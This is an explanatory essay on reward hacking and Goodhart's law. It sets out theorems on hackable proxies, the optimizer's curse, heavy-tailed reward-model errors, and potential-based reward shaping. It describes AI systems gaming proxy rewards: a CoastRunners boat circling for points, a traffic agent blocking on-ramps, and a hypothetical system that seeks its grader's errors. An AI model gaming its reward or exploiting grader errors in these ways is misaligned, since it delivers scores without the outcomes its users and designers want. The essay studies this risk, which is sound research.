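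The theorem also applies if we keep only policies within a small margin of the best score, or only policies that almost always take the same action in each state, because both sets contain open sets. The inversions are therefore not limited to terrible or erratic policies that no sensible training process would produce.

The theorem gives another reason why ranking every pair of a language model's responses correctly isn't enough. Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and a reward model scores them 2, 1.5 and 0, which puts them in the correct order. A policy that always gives B has a true reward of 1 and a score of 1.5. A policy that gives A 55% of the time and C 45% of the time has a true reward of 1.1 and a score of 1.1, so the score ranks the worse policy higher. An optimizer that reached the maximum score would still choose A. The inversion matters if training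 stops early or if a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, as one usually does.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned reward models are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using such models to train a policy in a controlled setting and then testing the policy before release.

### When there are only finitely many policies

The second theorem is more encouraging. For any finite set of policies, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does.

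To find a proxy that loses a distinction without inverting any ranking, we can start with the true reward and gradually change it toward its negative, which reverses every ranking. Two policies must tie before they can switch places, so we stop at the first tie. With the eight cleaning policies, we can start at [1, 1, 1] and lower the kitchen's reward. The first tie comes at [1, 1, 0], when cleaning the kitchen becomes worth no more than doing nothing.

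As Skalse and colleagues stated it, the theorem required only that at least two of the policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this isn't quite enough. If there are exactly two policies, a proxy is equivalent to the true reward if it ranks them the same way, hackable if it ranks them the other way, and trivial if it ties them. The same problem arises with any number of policies whose visit counts lie on a single line, because the whole ranking then depends on which end of the line the reward function scores higher. The corrected theorem requires that the visit counts not all lie on one line. The rest of the proof still works, and the condition is easy to meet.

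The theorem is useful when a developer is choosing from, say, ten finished models, but it guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, not that a particular reward model is safe. The construction also starts from the true reward, which developers don't have, and the resulting proxy may preserve a distinction they want it to ignore. Skalse and colleagues describe an environment with two states and four deterministic policies in which, for one ordering of the policies, no reward function can tie the middle two without either tying all four or reversing another pair.

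### Inversions caused by a wrong model of the world

A system can have the right reward function and still rank policies wrongly because it makes bad predictions. Many planning systems use a world model, a learned prediction of the results of each action. If a robot's world model wrongly predicts that vacuuming the attic will also clean the bedroom, the robot will overrate policies that vacuum the attic, however accurately it values clean rooms.

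*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two world models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders under the same reward function. This is the evaluator-error sense of the word. The paper treats this and reward hacking as cases of value inversion, in which two ways of assigning values to policies rank a pair in opposite orders.

The proof with straight contour lines doesn't carry over, because a policy's value is not linear in the world model's probabilities. Each prediction affects where the system expects to be at every later step. The paper instead considers small changes to a policy. If some change raises the policy's value under one model and lowers it under the other, then small steps in that direction and in the opposite direction give two policies that form an inversion. If no such change exists anywhere in the open set, the two values always rise and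 fall together. The paper then uses the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities to prove that the two models give the same ranking everywhere. So on any set of policies that contains an open set, two non-trivial world models either agree on the whole ranking or produce an inversion. The proof covers any two value functions of this kind, so Skalse and colleagues' first theorem follows as a special case.

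In the finite case, by contrast, the paper finds no general guarantee that an unexploitable but imperfect world model exists, even under the corrected conditions. In its counterexample, one policy earns the full reward at every step whatever the world is like, one never earns anything, and a third always falls in between. Every world model ranks these policies the same way, so no imperfect ranking exists, but there is also no risk of choosing a worse policy over a better one.

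The paper also measures how far ahead a system can plan before errors in its world model could cause a serious inversion. Suppose that each step earns between 0 and 1, and that we tolerate an inversion unless the two models disagree by more than ε in each direction. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the models give to any event one step ahead. The safe horizon, in steps, is

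*H* = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

If ε = 1, which is the most a single step can earn, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. With δ = 1%, the system can safely plan about 11 steps ahead. Planning 101 steps ahead requires δ = 0.01%, so a horizon about ten times as long requires a hundred times the accuracy.

### Is hackability too strict?

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which is about correcting flawed proxies, repeats the point. The definition ignores the size of the loss, so two reward functions count as hackable even if an inversion lowers the true reward by only a millionth of a point.

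The definition also counts policies that have a low score but a high true reward. A robot learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change without raising its dishwashing score, but it is very unlikely to find this policy in training. Skalse and colleagues worry more about simple good behaviours with low scores. These could appear early in training and make the proxy look trustworthy, until further training moves the policy away from them. The theorems don't address how likely a search is to reach an inversion.

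Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that the definition doesn't explain what makes a proxy reasonable. Training a system to maximize the negative of the true reward will lower the true reward, but people don't call this reward hacking, because nobody would have used that score as a proxy. At the other extreme, the only proxies that pass the first theorem's test are the true reward itself or a rescaled copy of it, and developers almost never have either.

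Their alternative starts from how designers choose proxies. In one of their simulations, a system controls a few autonomous cars among many human drivers, and the true reward is the negative of everyone's total commuting time. Average speed seems like a good proxy, because in ordinary traffic higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But a system trained to maximize average speed used its cars to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward was −57,380, compared with −2,280 under a policy that imitates human driving.

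Laidlaw and colleagues call the policy that represents ordinary behaviour the base policy. A proxy is *r*-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is *r* > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Such a proxy is hackable if a policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the base policy. Requiring a positive correlation rules out the negated reward, whose correlation is −1. The base policy's true reward is also a natural threshold for harm, because a designer whose trained system does worse could have used the base policy instead.

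I think this is closer to what people usually mean by reward hacking, but it excludes some bad outcomes. If training first doubles the true reward and then loses almost all of the gain, the final policy still beats the base policy, so it doesn't count as hacking.

### Low average error can still mean a large loss

A reward model with a small average error on its training data is usually also well correlated with the true reward on that data, but neither property limits how much harm maximizing its score can do.

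Suppose the training data contain 10,000 kinds of answer, all equally common, with true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. The reward model scores every kind correctly except confident nonsense, which has a true reward of 0 but gets a score of 2. The average error is 2/10,000, and the correlation with the true reward is above 0.99. An optimizer that picks the highest-scoring answer will always pick the nonsense. Its regret, the true reward it loses compared with the best option, is 1, the worst possible.

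We can also work out how low the error must be to limit regret. Let ε now be the average error, and suppose that every option makes up at least a fraction *p* of the training data. The optimizer picks an option that scores at least as high as the truly best one, so the regret is at most the sum of the errors on those two options. That sum is at most ε/*p*, because anything larger would push the average error above ε. In the example, ε/*p* is 2, which guarantees nothing when all true rewards lie between 0 and 1. To guarantee regret below 0.1, the average error would have to be below 0.00001.

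So for any data that cover every option, some level of error is low enough, but no level above zero is low enough for all data. This is a problem for language models, which can produce so many different responses that almost all of them have a *p* of practically zero.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends on how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. With each gain measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

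true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)].

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how differently the two policies behave. For each state and action, the ratio is how often the new policy visits it divided by how often the base policy does. The divergence is the average of (ratio − 1)² over the base policy's behaviour.

The formula follows from writing the proxy as *r* times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy. A new policy can gain proxy reward by raising either part. The square-root term is the most it can gain from the remainder, so any gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

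If *r* = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 with χ² = 1 guarantees a true gain of at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. In the example of confident nonsense, the proxy gain is about 5.2, but always choosing one answer in 10,000 makes χ² equal to 9,999. The square-root term is then about 6.9, so the formula allows a loss of 1.7 standard deviations, which is almost exactly what the optimizer loses.

Developers of language models already use a related penalty, but it usually compares the probabilities of individual actions, not how often each situation arises. The difference can be large when a system acts over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy could give only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step and still let glucose drift far outside the healthy range. The median true reward was −74,800 with the χ² penalty on actions,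 slightly worse than the base policy's −72,600, and −47,600 with the penalty on visited states and actions. In the traffic simulation, the penalty on visited states and actions improved the true reward to −1,150, about twice as good as the base policy.

These results use the best penalty strength for each method, which Laidlaw and colleagues could identify because they could measure the true reward in their simulations. The formula also requires *r*, the correlation with the true reward. A developer normally can't measure the true reward, so they would have to estimate both *r* and the best penalty strength.

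### When maximizing a proxy makes things worse

An inversion needn't matter much if maximizing the proxy still leaves things better than they were. In 2020, the AI researchers Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a model of when maximizing the proxy fails to improve things. The philosopher Neth defends a revised version of their conclusion in *Against Proxy Optimization*.

In the model, a state of the world is a list of features, such as how much happiness and beauty it contains. The true utility depends on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some. Increasing any feature uses resources, which are limited, and each feature has a lowest possible level, its floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that when the proxy reaches its maximum, every feature it leaves out is at its floor. If one weren't, we could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the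 proxy includes, which would raise the proxy.

Neth gives an example with happiness *x* and beauty *y*. The true utility is *x* + *y*, the budget limits 2ˣ + 2ʸ to at most 20, and neither feature can fall below 0. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total utility of 6.64. Maximizing happiness alone leads to about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. This lowers utility from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with 3 of each, but raises it slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if the world started with 2 of each.

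Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called Compactness to show that the loss could be severe. Roughly, it requires that if some features keep falling without limit, no feasible increase in the others can keep the true utility above a fixed level. Under this condition, maximizing the proxy can push the true utility below any given level, provided the lower bound on some omitted feature is low enough.

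Neth makes two objections. The floors may not be that low, and a world that starts with 2 of each feature meets the condition but still ends up better off. The condition also fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. If we map *x* + *y* onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing the order of the states, maximizing happiness does the same kind of damage, but Compactness no longer holds.

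Neth proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance** holds if every best possible state keeps at least one omitted feature above its floor. Maximizing the proxy then can't lead to a best state.
- **Actual Balance** holds if some omitted feature is above its floor now, and every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy then leaves things worse than they are now.

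Actual Balance holds in the world that starts with 3 of each feature, because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails in the world that starts with 2 of each.

Neth's account fits the examples better than Compactness does, but Actual Balance assumes much of what it is meant to show. Once we know that the omitted features end at their floors, the conclusion needs only the further claim that this would be worse than the present, which is what Actual Balance states. We therefore have to defend it case by case. In Neth's example, a university department maximizes its number of publications, and it seems right that no number of insignificant papers would make up for having no significant ones. The argument also depends on the shared budget. If a system could give truthful answers without giving up any confidence or style, a score that ignored truth would give it no reason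 to drop them. Finally, the results describe only where the optimization ends up, not how soon the damage begins.

Neth points out that building a system that obeys the axioms of expected utility doesn't avoid the problem, because the axioms allow any utility function. We could also require the system to learn our preferences, but under the usual assumptions this is equivalent to learning our utility function, so it is no easier than constructing a good proxy.

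Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy as optimization proceeds, so that it always includes the features that currently matter most and least to the true utility. That requires measuring the true utility, but people use proxies because they can't measure it. Neth prefers stopping optimization when the true utility starts to fall. This requires knowing only whether the true utility is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell if the harm is delayed or has another cause.

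## Probability models of how selection finds a score's errors

Skalse and colleagues' theorems show that inversions almost always exist, but not how likely an optimizer is to find one. The likelihood depends on how large the score's errors are, which options they affect, and how many options the optimizer tries.

### Why the top score is usually too high

Suppose ten answers are all worth exactly zero, and a reward model scores each of them with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If we keep the answer with the highest score, that score will average 1.54, because we have kept the answer with the largest positive error. With 1,000 answers, it will average 3.24.

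Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They were writing for decision analysts, who estimate each alternative's value and recommend the one with the highest estimate. That alternative tends to turn out worse than its estimate, even when the analyst has no bias for or against any alternative. Smith and Winkler suggest that this may be one reason decision makers distrust such analyses.

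The effect is weaker when the options differ in true value. If one option is far better than the rest, it gets the highest score whatever the errors are, so its error averages zero. In 2007 Smith and Winkler corrected a mistake in their simulations, but still found that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

Their remedy, "disciplined skepticism", is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a view of what options like these are usually worth and moves each estimate toward it, moving noisier estimates further. If all the estimates are equally noisy and the analyst expects the same of every option, this lowers the top estimate without changing which option is on top. It can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose ten ordinary answers are each worth 1 and the score's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.1, while ten strange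 answers are each worth 0 and the errors on them have a standard deviation of 2. A strange answer will get the highest score about 96% of the time. An analyst who knew how noisy the strange answers' scores were would discount them heavily, but an ordinary reward model returns only a number, with no estimate of its noise. If the analyst underestimates the noise for some kind of answer, a wide search will still tend to pick answers of that kind.

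### Errors that underrate good options

A score can also be too low, but these errors usually matter much less. Suppose 100 answers have true values from 1 to 100, and their scores are correct for all but one. If the answer worth 60 gets a score of 10, an optimizer that picks the highest score still picks the answer worth 100. A single downward error can change the choice only if it affects the best answer, and the optimizer then loses at most 1 by picking the answer worth 99.

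Now suppose the score rates the answer worth 60 at 110, an error of the same size in the other direction. The optimizer picks that answer and loses 40. The harmless error creates 49 inversions and the harmful one only 40, so counting inversions would misjudge which error is worse. An upward error moves a bad option to the top of the ranking, where the optimizer chooses, while a downward error moves a good option away from the top, where another good option can usually take its place.

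There may not be another good option to select if the score underrates every good option of some kind. For example, one critic scored all long responses too low, so the policy could raise its score only by writing shorter ones.

### Goodhart's Curse

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Yudkowsky combined it with the optimizer's curse and called the result Goodhart's Curse. Suppose that designers give a powerful AI system a proxy U, which they hope matches the true reward V. If the system searches widely for high values of U, it will tend to find the places where U is higher than V. This can happen without any ill will in the system, because very high values of U are more likely than ordinary values to contain a large upward error.

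Smith and Winkler's decision makers want V, so they are the ones disappointed. If a system's goal is U, its users bear the loss instead.

An obvious fix is to make the system treat U as an estimate too. This can close the gap between U and the target T that the designers define, but not the gap between T and V. Yudkowsky imagines designers who define T in terms of facts about human brains, which the system doesn't know yet but can learn. As it learns more, it corrects U where it overestimates T. But if the designers' definition implies that people want whatever their brains crave most, a system that learns everything about brains might conclude that it should give everyone heroin. It then wouldn't treat people's protests as evidence, because it would already know everything that T depends on.

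Yudkowsky also acknowledges that nobody had convincingly worked out when Goodhart's Curse applies. In the textbook case, the curse is fairly mild.

### Bell curves, where harder selection keeps helping

Let each option's score be U = V + X, where V is its true reward and X is the error. Suppose V and X are independent and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Half of the variance in the score then comes from the error.

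The variances of V and X add, so U has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest of 1,000 scores averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. V and X have the same distribution and we know only their sum, so we should expect each to have contributed half. The option with the highest score is therefore worth about 2.3 on average.

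So the score is twice the option's worth, but the option is still much better than a random one, which would be worth 0 on average. If we could choose by V directly, we would get 3.24. Selecting from more options increases both the worth of the chosen option and the gap between its score and its worth. The best of ten scores averages 2.2 and its option is worth 1.1, while the best of a million averages 6.9 and its option is worth 3.4.

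Noisier scores don't change this pattern. If V has variance *v* and X has variance *w*, the expected true reward of an option with score *u* is

E[V | U = *u*] = *u* × *v* / (*v* + *w*).

If the errors have three times the standard deviation of the true rewards, the error variance *w* is nine times the reward variance *v*, and the true reward is on average only a tenth of the score. The expected reward still rises with the score, so the highest-scoring option is still the best choice. An upward error in the winning score therefore doesn't prove that we should have selected less hard.

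### One worthless answer at the top

An invented example with 100 answers shows how selection can lose everything it gained. The score ranks 99 of the answers in the correct order, and their true values run from 1 to 99. The remaining answer is worth 0, but the score ranks it above all the others.

The score gives a ranking, so it has no cycles. It is also 98% accurate, since of the 4,950 pairs of answers, it gets only the 99 that include the worthless answer wrong.

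Now draw *n* answers at random, without putting any back, and keep the one with the highest score. The worthless answer is in the draw with probability *n*/100, and if it is, we keep it and get 0. Otherwise we keep the best of *n* numbers drawn from 1 to 99. The numbers that we didn't draw fall into *n* + 1 gaps: one below our lowest number, one above our highest, and the rest in between. By symmetry, the gaps have the same average size, which is (99 − *n*)/(*n* + 1). Our highest number is 99 minus the top gap, so on average it is

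99 − (99 − *n*)/(*n* + 1) = 100*n*/(*n* + 1).

We get this only when the worthless answer isn't in the draw, which has probability (100 − *n*)/100. Multiplying the two gives the expected true value of best-of-*n*:

*n*(100 − *n*)/(*n* + 1).

The table compares this with the average score, assuming the ordinary answers score from 1 to 99 and the worthless one scores 100.

| Answers drawn (*n*) | Chance of drawing the worthless answer | Average score of the answer kept | Average true value |
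| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| 9 | 9% | 90.9 | 81.9 |
| 25 | 25% | 97.1 | 72.1 |
| 50 | 50% | 99.0 | 49.0 |
| 100 | 100% | 100 | 0 |

The score keeps rising as *n* increases to 100, but the average true value peaks at *n* = 9. The benefit of selection is gone by *n* = 50, and at *n* = 100 the result is as bad as it could be.

As in the earlier example of confident nonsense, the errors are small overall but occur where they do the most harm. Here they give the worst answer the highest score, whereas in the bell-curve case the errors were unrelated to the true rewards, so a high score was always some evidence of a good answer.

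### Rare, enormous errors

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If Q gives the probability of each output under the starting policy and P gives it under the new one, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(*x*) · log(P(*x*)/Q(*x*)), summed over all outputs *x*.

The divergence is 0 if the two policies are the same, and it grows as the new policy makes some outputs more likely than they were. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether this penalty protects the true reward depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

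A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. The bell curve is light-tailed, and its extreme values are so rare that we can practically ignore them. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of stock returns, a single extreme value can outweigh all the other values combined.

Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can get arbitrarily high proxy reward while its KL divergence from the original policy stays arbitrarily close to zero. The new policy behaves almost exactly like the original, but very occasionally produces an output with a huge upward error. Suppose it raises the chance of an error above *t* to 10/*t*. Those errors then add at least about 10 to its average proxy reward, since 10/*t* × *t* = 10. The KL divergence is roughly the new probability times the logarithm of the ratio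 of the new probability to the old one. The table gives this divergence for a heavy tail, where the original chance of an error above *t* was 1/*t*³, and for a light tail, where it was e^(−*t*).

| Size of error (*t*) | New probability | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

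With the heavy tail, the policy can make its errors rarer and larger until they add almost nothing to the penalty. With the light tail, the penalty stays near 10, because larger errors were so improbable under the starting policy that making them happen incurs a large penalty. In the heavy-tailed case, the policy stays so close to its starting point that it can't have gained much true reward, provided that true reward is light-tailed. The result is enormous proxy reward with no real improvement, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

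The χ² divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend would detect this particular trick, because it squares the ratio of the probabilities. For the heavy-tailed policies in the table, the divergence rises from about 10,000 to about 100 million.

The problem can also arise without the penalty. Kwa and colleagues consider a simpler optimizer, which accepts any output whose score is above a threshold. Suppose the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has a much lighter tail. Then, as the threshold rises, the average true reward of the accepted outputs falls back to that of a random output. For example, to pass a threshold of 1,000, an output worth 0 needs an error above 1,000, and an output worth 2 needs an error above 998. If the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*³, the better output is only 0.6% more likely to pass, so passing is almost no evidence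 of quality. With bell-curve errors and a threshold of just 10, the better output is about 80 million times more likely to pass.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and there is no limit to how good an output can be, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. For slightly lighter tails, raising the threshold has the same effect. The bell-curve example is one case of this.

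### Which case are real reward models in?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used the medium-sized one to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the scores roughly followed a bell curve, although the medium-sized model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for strings of tokens with very high scores. The best string was so unlikely that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13, yet the policy would gain less than 0.03 points of reward. Heavy tails would instead allow a large gain in reward with a small divergence. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, though, and both models are old and small by current standards.

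The errors are probably not independent of the true reward, so light tails are less reassuring than they would otherwise be. Kwa and colleagues point out that experiments have found true reward falling under heavy optimization, which their theorem rules out for errors that are both light-tailed and independent. They suspect that the outputs with the largest errors also tend to have features that people dislike. The invented example with 100 answers is an extreme case of this, since its only large error is on its worst answer.

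Selection can also fail when the errors average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give a case in which true reward is normally distributed with a variance of 1. The score's errors have a mean of 0 and a variance of 4 for outputs with a true reward between −1 and 1, and the score is exactly right for all other outputs. A very high score requires either extraordinary quality or a large error, and large errors are much more common here, so nearly all the top-scoring outputs are mediocre. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true reward of these top outputs approaches 0 as the score threshold rises. It actually approaches 1, because among the outputs with errors, those with a true reward near 1 need the smallest error to reach a given score. That is still far below the true reward of the excellent outputs that the score rates correctly.

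Capping the reward would prevent catastrophic Goodhart, since a bounded error can't be enormous. But a cap suits some tasks better than others. A system that trades stocks under a capped reward would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

### Walls

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain without using random errors why true reward can rise and then fall. They use Skalse and colleagues' map of policies, on which each reward function rises steadily in one direction. They add that the possible policies form a region of this map with flat sides, because a robot has limited time and can't be in two rooms at once.

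Suppose the proxy reward is the distance east plus the distance north, and the true reward is the distance north minus half the distance east. The directions in which the two rewards increase fastest are about 72° apart. A wall runs east-west, one mile north of the starting point.

The optimizer starts at zero and heads northeast, which is where the proxy reward rises fastest. After one mile east and one mile north it reaches the wall, with a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 0.5. It can't go further north, so it turns east along the wall. Two miles later the proxy reward has risen to 4, but the true reward has fallen to −0.5, which is worse than at the start.

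Both rewards rise on the open ground as long as their directions are less than 90° apart, so the early results look good. The wall causes the trouble by blocking the part of the movement that raised both rewards and leaving the part that raised only the proxy. A wall that ran from north to south would have turned the optimizer north, and both rewards would have kept rising. But each new wall is another chance to turn the wrong way, and Karwowski and colleagues prove that the path gains proxy reward more slowly after each turn. So the risk grows with optimization pressure and shrinks as the two directions get closer.

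They tested this in small simulated environments, including grids and randomly generated decision problems, with proxies that ranged from close copies of the true reward to unrelated rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, though the rate may differ in more complex environments.

A developer can use the same picture to decide when to stop optimizing. Suppose we know that the true reward's direction is within some angle θ of the proxy's. If the optimizer is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, the true reward could be falling only if φ + θ is more than 90°. On the open ground in the example, φ is 0° and θ is 72°, so it is safe to continue. Along the wall, φ is 45° and the total is 117°, so the developer would stop at the wall, where the true reward is 0.5.

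In the experiments, stopping by this rule prevented the fall in every case, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because the rule stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall, even if the actual one would keep rising. A developer also has to know θ, because the rule may give no protection if the real angle is larger than the one they assumed.

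### Does it matter what the system wants?

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that some designs make this problem much worse than it has to be. He imagines two children, one who cares only about doing what his mother would rate as hard work and good behaviour, and one who cares about working hard and behaving well. They act alike while they are young. As the first child gets smarter, he learns that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans more highly if they involve the teacher, so he spends more time near the gym. Eventually he might find a bizarre sequence of actions that makes her give an absurdly high rating. The second child has no reason to look for anything like that, because it wouldn't help him work hard.

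Turner argued that a system whose only goal is a high grade has an incentive to look for the grader's errors, since an error that raises the grade serves that goal as well as a real improvement does. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against a system as intelligent as the one it grades. He advised building systems that aim for what the grade is meant to measure instead of for high grades.

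This argument is about a trained system's goals, not the use of grades to train it. A developer can reward a model with a grader's scores and end up with one whose goals don't involve scores at all. Turner also doesn't object to a person thinking of five plans and picking the one that sounds most fun, because that person's aim in life isn't to find a highly rated plan.

Rohin Shah replied that the second child has a similar problem, because somebody has to give him his values and that process can go wrong too. He might come to value difficult challenges, for example, and enrol in harder and harder courses while his grades fall. If developers want a system that values diamonds but mistakenly reward it for pictures of diamonds, they may get one that values the pictures and pursues them with all its intelligence. Shah also thinks that a grader doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the system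 can't exploit its remaining errors. Other critics compared such systems with people, who have real values and still talk themselves into cults and destructive ideologies. A system that did as much thinking as a whole society would come across many more such ideas.

Turner answered that values don't have to be exactly right. For example, someone who loves pink diamonds and someone who loves white diamonds will both make diamonds. He agreed that a system with good values could still be fooled by a plan that looked better than it was, but said that such a system would want to avoid being fooled, while a system that wanted high grades would welcome it.

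Turner seems right that this difference in motive matters. Like the agent that paid to check its long answer, a system that wants diamonds has a reason to look for its own mistakes and to discount its estimates as Smith and Winkler recommend. But his critics are right that wanting diamonds doesn't exempt it from the optimizer's curse, because the mathematics of selection doesn't depend on what the system wants. If it considers a million plans and picks the one it expects to produce the most diamonds, it will probably have overestimated that plan. If it considers only three, the overestimate will probably be much smaller, provided that the process that suggested them wasn't already selecting for the same error.

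## Cases in which a scoring error looks like a money pump

Some scoring errors closely resemble money pumps. An agent may go round in circles to collect reward, but it does so without having a preference cycle. A score may also change when someone rewords an answer without changing its meaning. This can create a preference cycle, but only if the agent treats the two wordings as the same answer.

### A boat that goes round in circles

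In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players get points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that researchers trained on those points, assuming that they would reflect the aim of finishing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

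In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist. They rewarded it for riding toward a goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point (quoted in Klassen 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

In a toy task, an agent starts in a corridor, three steps from a goal. It gets 1 point for each step toward the goal and loses nothing for steps away. The run ends when it reaches the goal or after 100 steps.

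| What the agent does | Points | Steps taken to reach the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walks straight to the goal | 3 | 3 |
| Steps forward and back ten times, then walks to the goal | 13 | 23 |
| Steps forward and back until time runs out | 50 | Never gets there |

The designers want the agent to reach the goal quickly, so they would rank these three policies in the opposite order, which makes every pair an inversion. The agent travels in a loop, but the points don't give it cyclic preferences, because expected total reward puts all policies in order, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

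The proof that nobody can pump a fixed score doesn't rule this loop out. It assumes that each option has its own score, so an agent that returns to an option also returns to its old score, and the gains around the loop add up to zero. In the corridor, the agent earns points for its moves and keeps them when it returns to the start. Standing at the start with 10 points is therefore a different outcome from standing there with none.

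Suppose a gatekeeper takes half a point from the agent for every lap. The agent will accept this, and the gatekeeper can keep collecting for as long as the run lasts. This still isn't a money pump, because each lap earns the agent 1 point and leaves it half a point better off by its own standard, while the designers lose.

### Taking the profit out of the loop

Designers often add extra rewards to guide an agent while it learns, which they call reward shaping. In 1999 the AI researchers Ng, Harada and Russell described a way to do this without making loops profitable. Give each state *s* a potential Φ(*s*), a number that says how promising the state is. Then pay the agent a bonus for moving from *s* to *s*′ equal to

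γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so a reward *k* steps from now counts γ^*k* times as much as one received now. If we ignore the discount, the agent gains the difference in potential when it steps forward and loses the same amount when it steps back.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out why this works. Add up the discounted bonuses over *T* steps, starting from state *s*₀. The potential of every state along the way appears once with a plus, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus, when it leaves. Only the two ends remain:

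total bonus = γ^*T* Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀).

If the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as *T* grows, leaving a total of −Φ(*s*₀) whatever the agent did. The stamp dealer failed because of the same cancellation.

We can check this in the corridor. Let γ be 0.9 and let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, so it is −3 at the start and 0 at the goal. An agent that walks straight there gets bonuses of 1.2, 1.1 and 1, which after discounting are 1.2, 0.99 and 0.81 and add up to 3. An agent that steps forward and back gets 1.2 and then −0.7, which is −0.63 after discounting. The first lap is therefore worth 0.57, and repeating it forever is worth 0.57/(1 − 0.81), which is also 3. Under the original rule of 1 point per forward step, with the same discount, walking straight to the goal earned 2.71 and pacing forever earned 5.26.

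Each lap still earns a positive bonus, at least with these potentials. Bahrpeyma warns that people sometimes overclaim by saying that a loop generates no shaping reward at all. The algebra shows only that no policy can raise its total by looping. Pacing gives the agent, bit by bit, the same 3 points it would have got by walking to the goal.

If the task has an end, the argument requires the potential to be zero at every final state. Otherwise, an agent in a corridor with two exits could have a reason to choose the exit with the higher potential. Other bonuses can be safe, but only under extra assumptions. For example, designers can reward an agent for exploring if they subtract every such bonus by the end of the run, in a way that doesn't depend on the agent's later actions. Bahrpeyma notes that without assumptions of this sort, only potential-based bonuses are guaranteed to leave the best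 policies unchanged.

### The errors that shaping leaves alone

Potential-based shaping can't change which policy is best, because every policy collects the same bonus from a given starting state. It can only change how quickly the agent learns that policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that this is true whether or not the potential is correct. A bad potential may still waste training time.

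The same guarantee means a good potential can't fix a bad reward. Suppose we keep the points for hitting targets in CoastRunners and add a potential-based bonus for progress around the course. If circling in the lagoon used to earn 200 points more than finishing the race, it still does.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the boat race differently, treating the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it wasn't potential-based. After a lap of the lagoon, the boat and the targets are back where they were, so a potential-based version would have to take away a target's points when the target reappeared, and circling would gain nothing.

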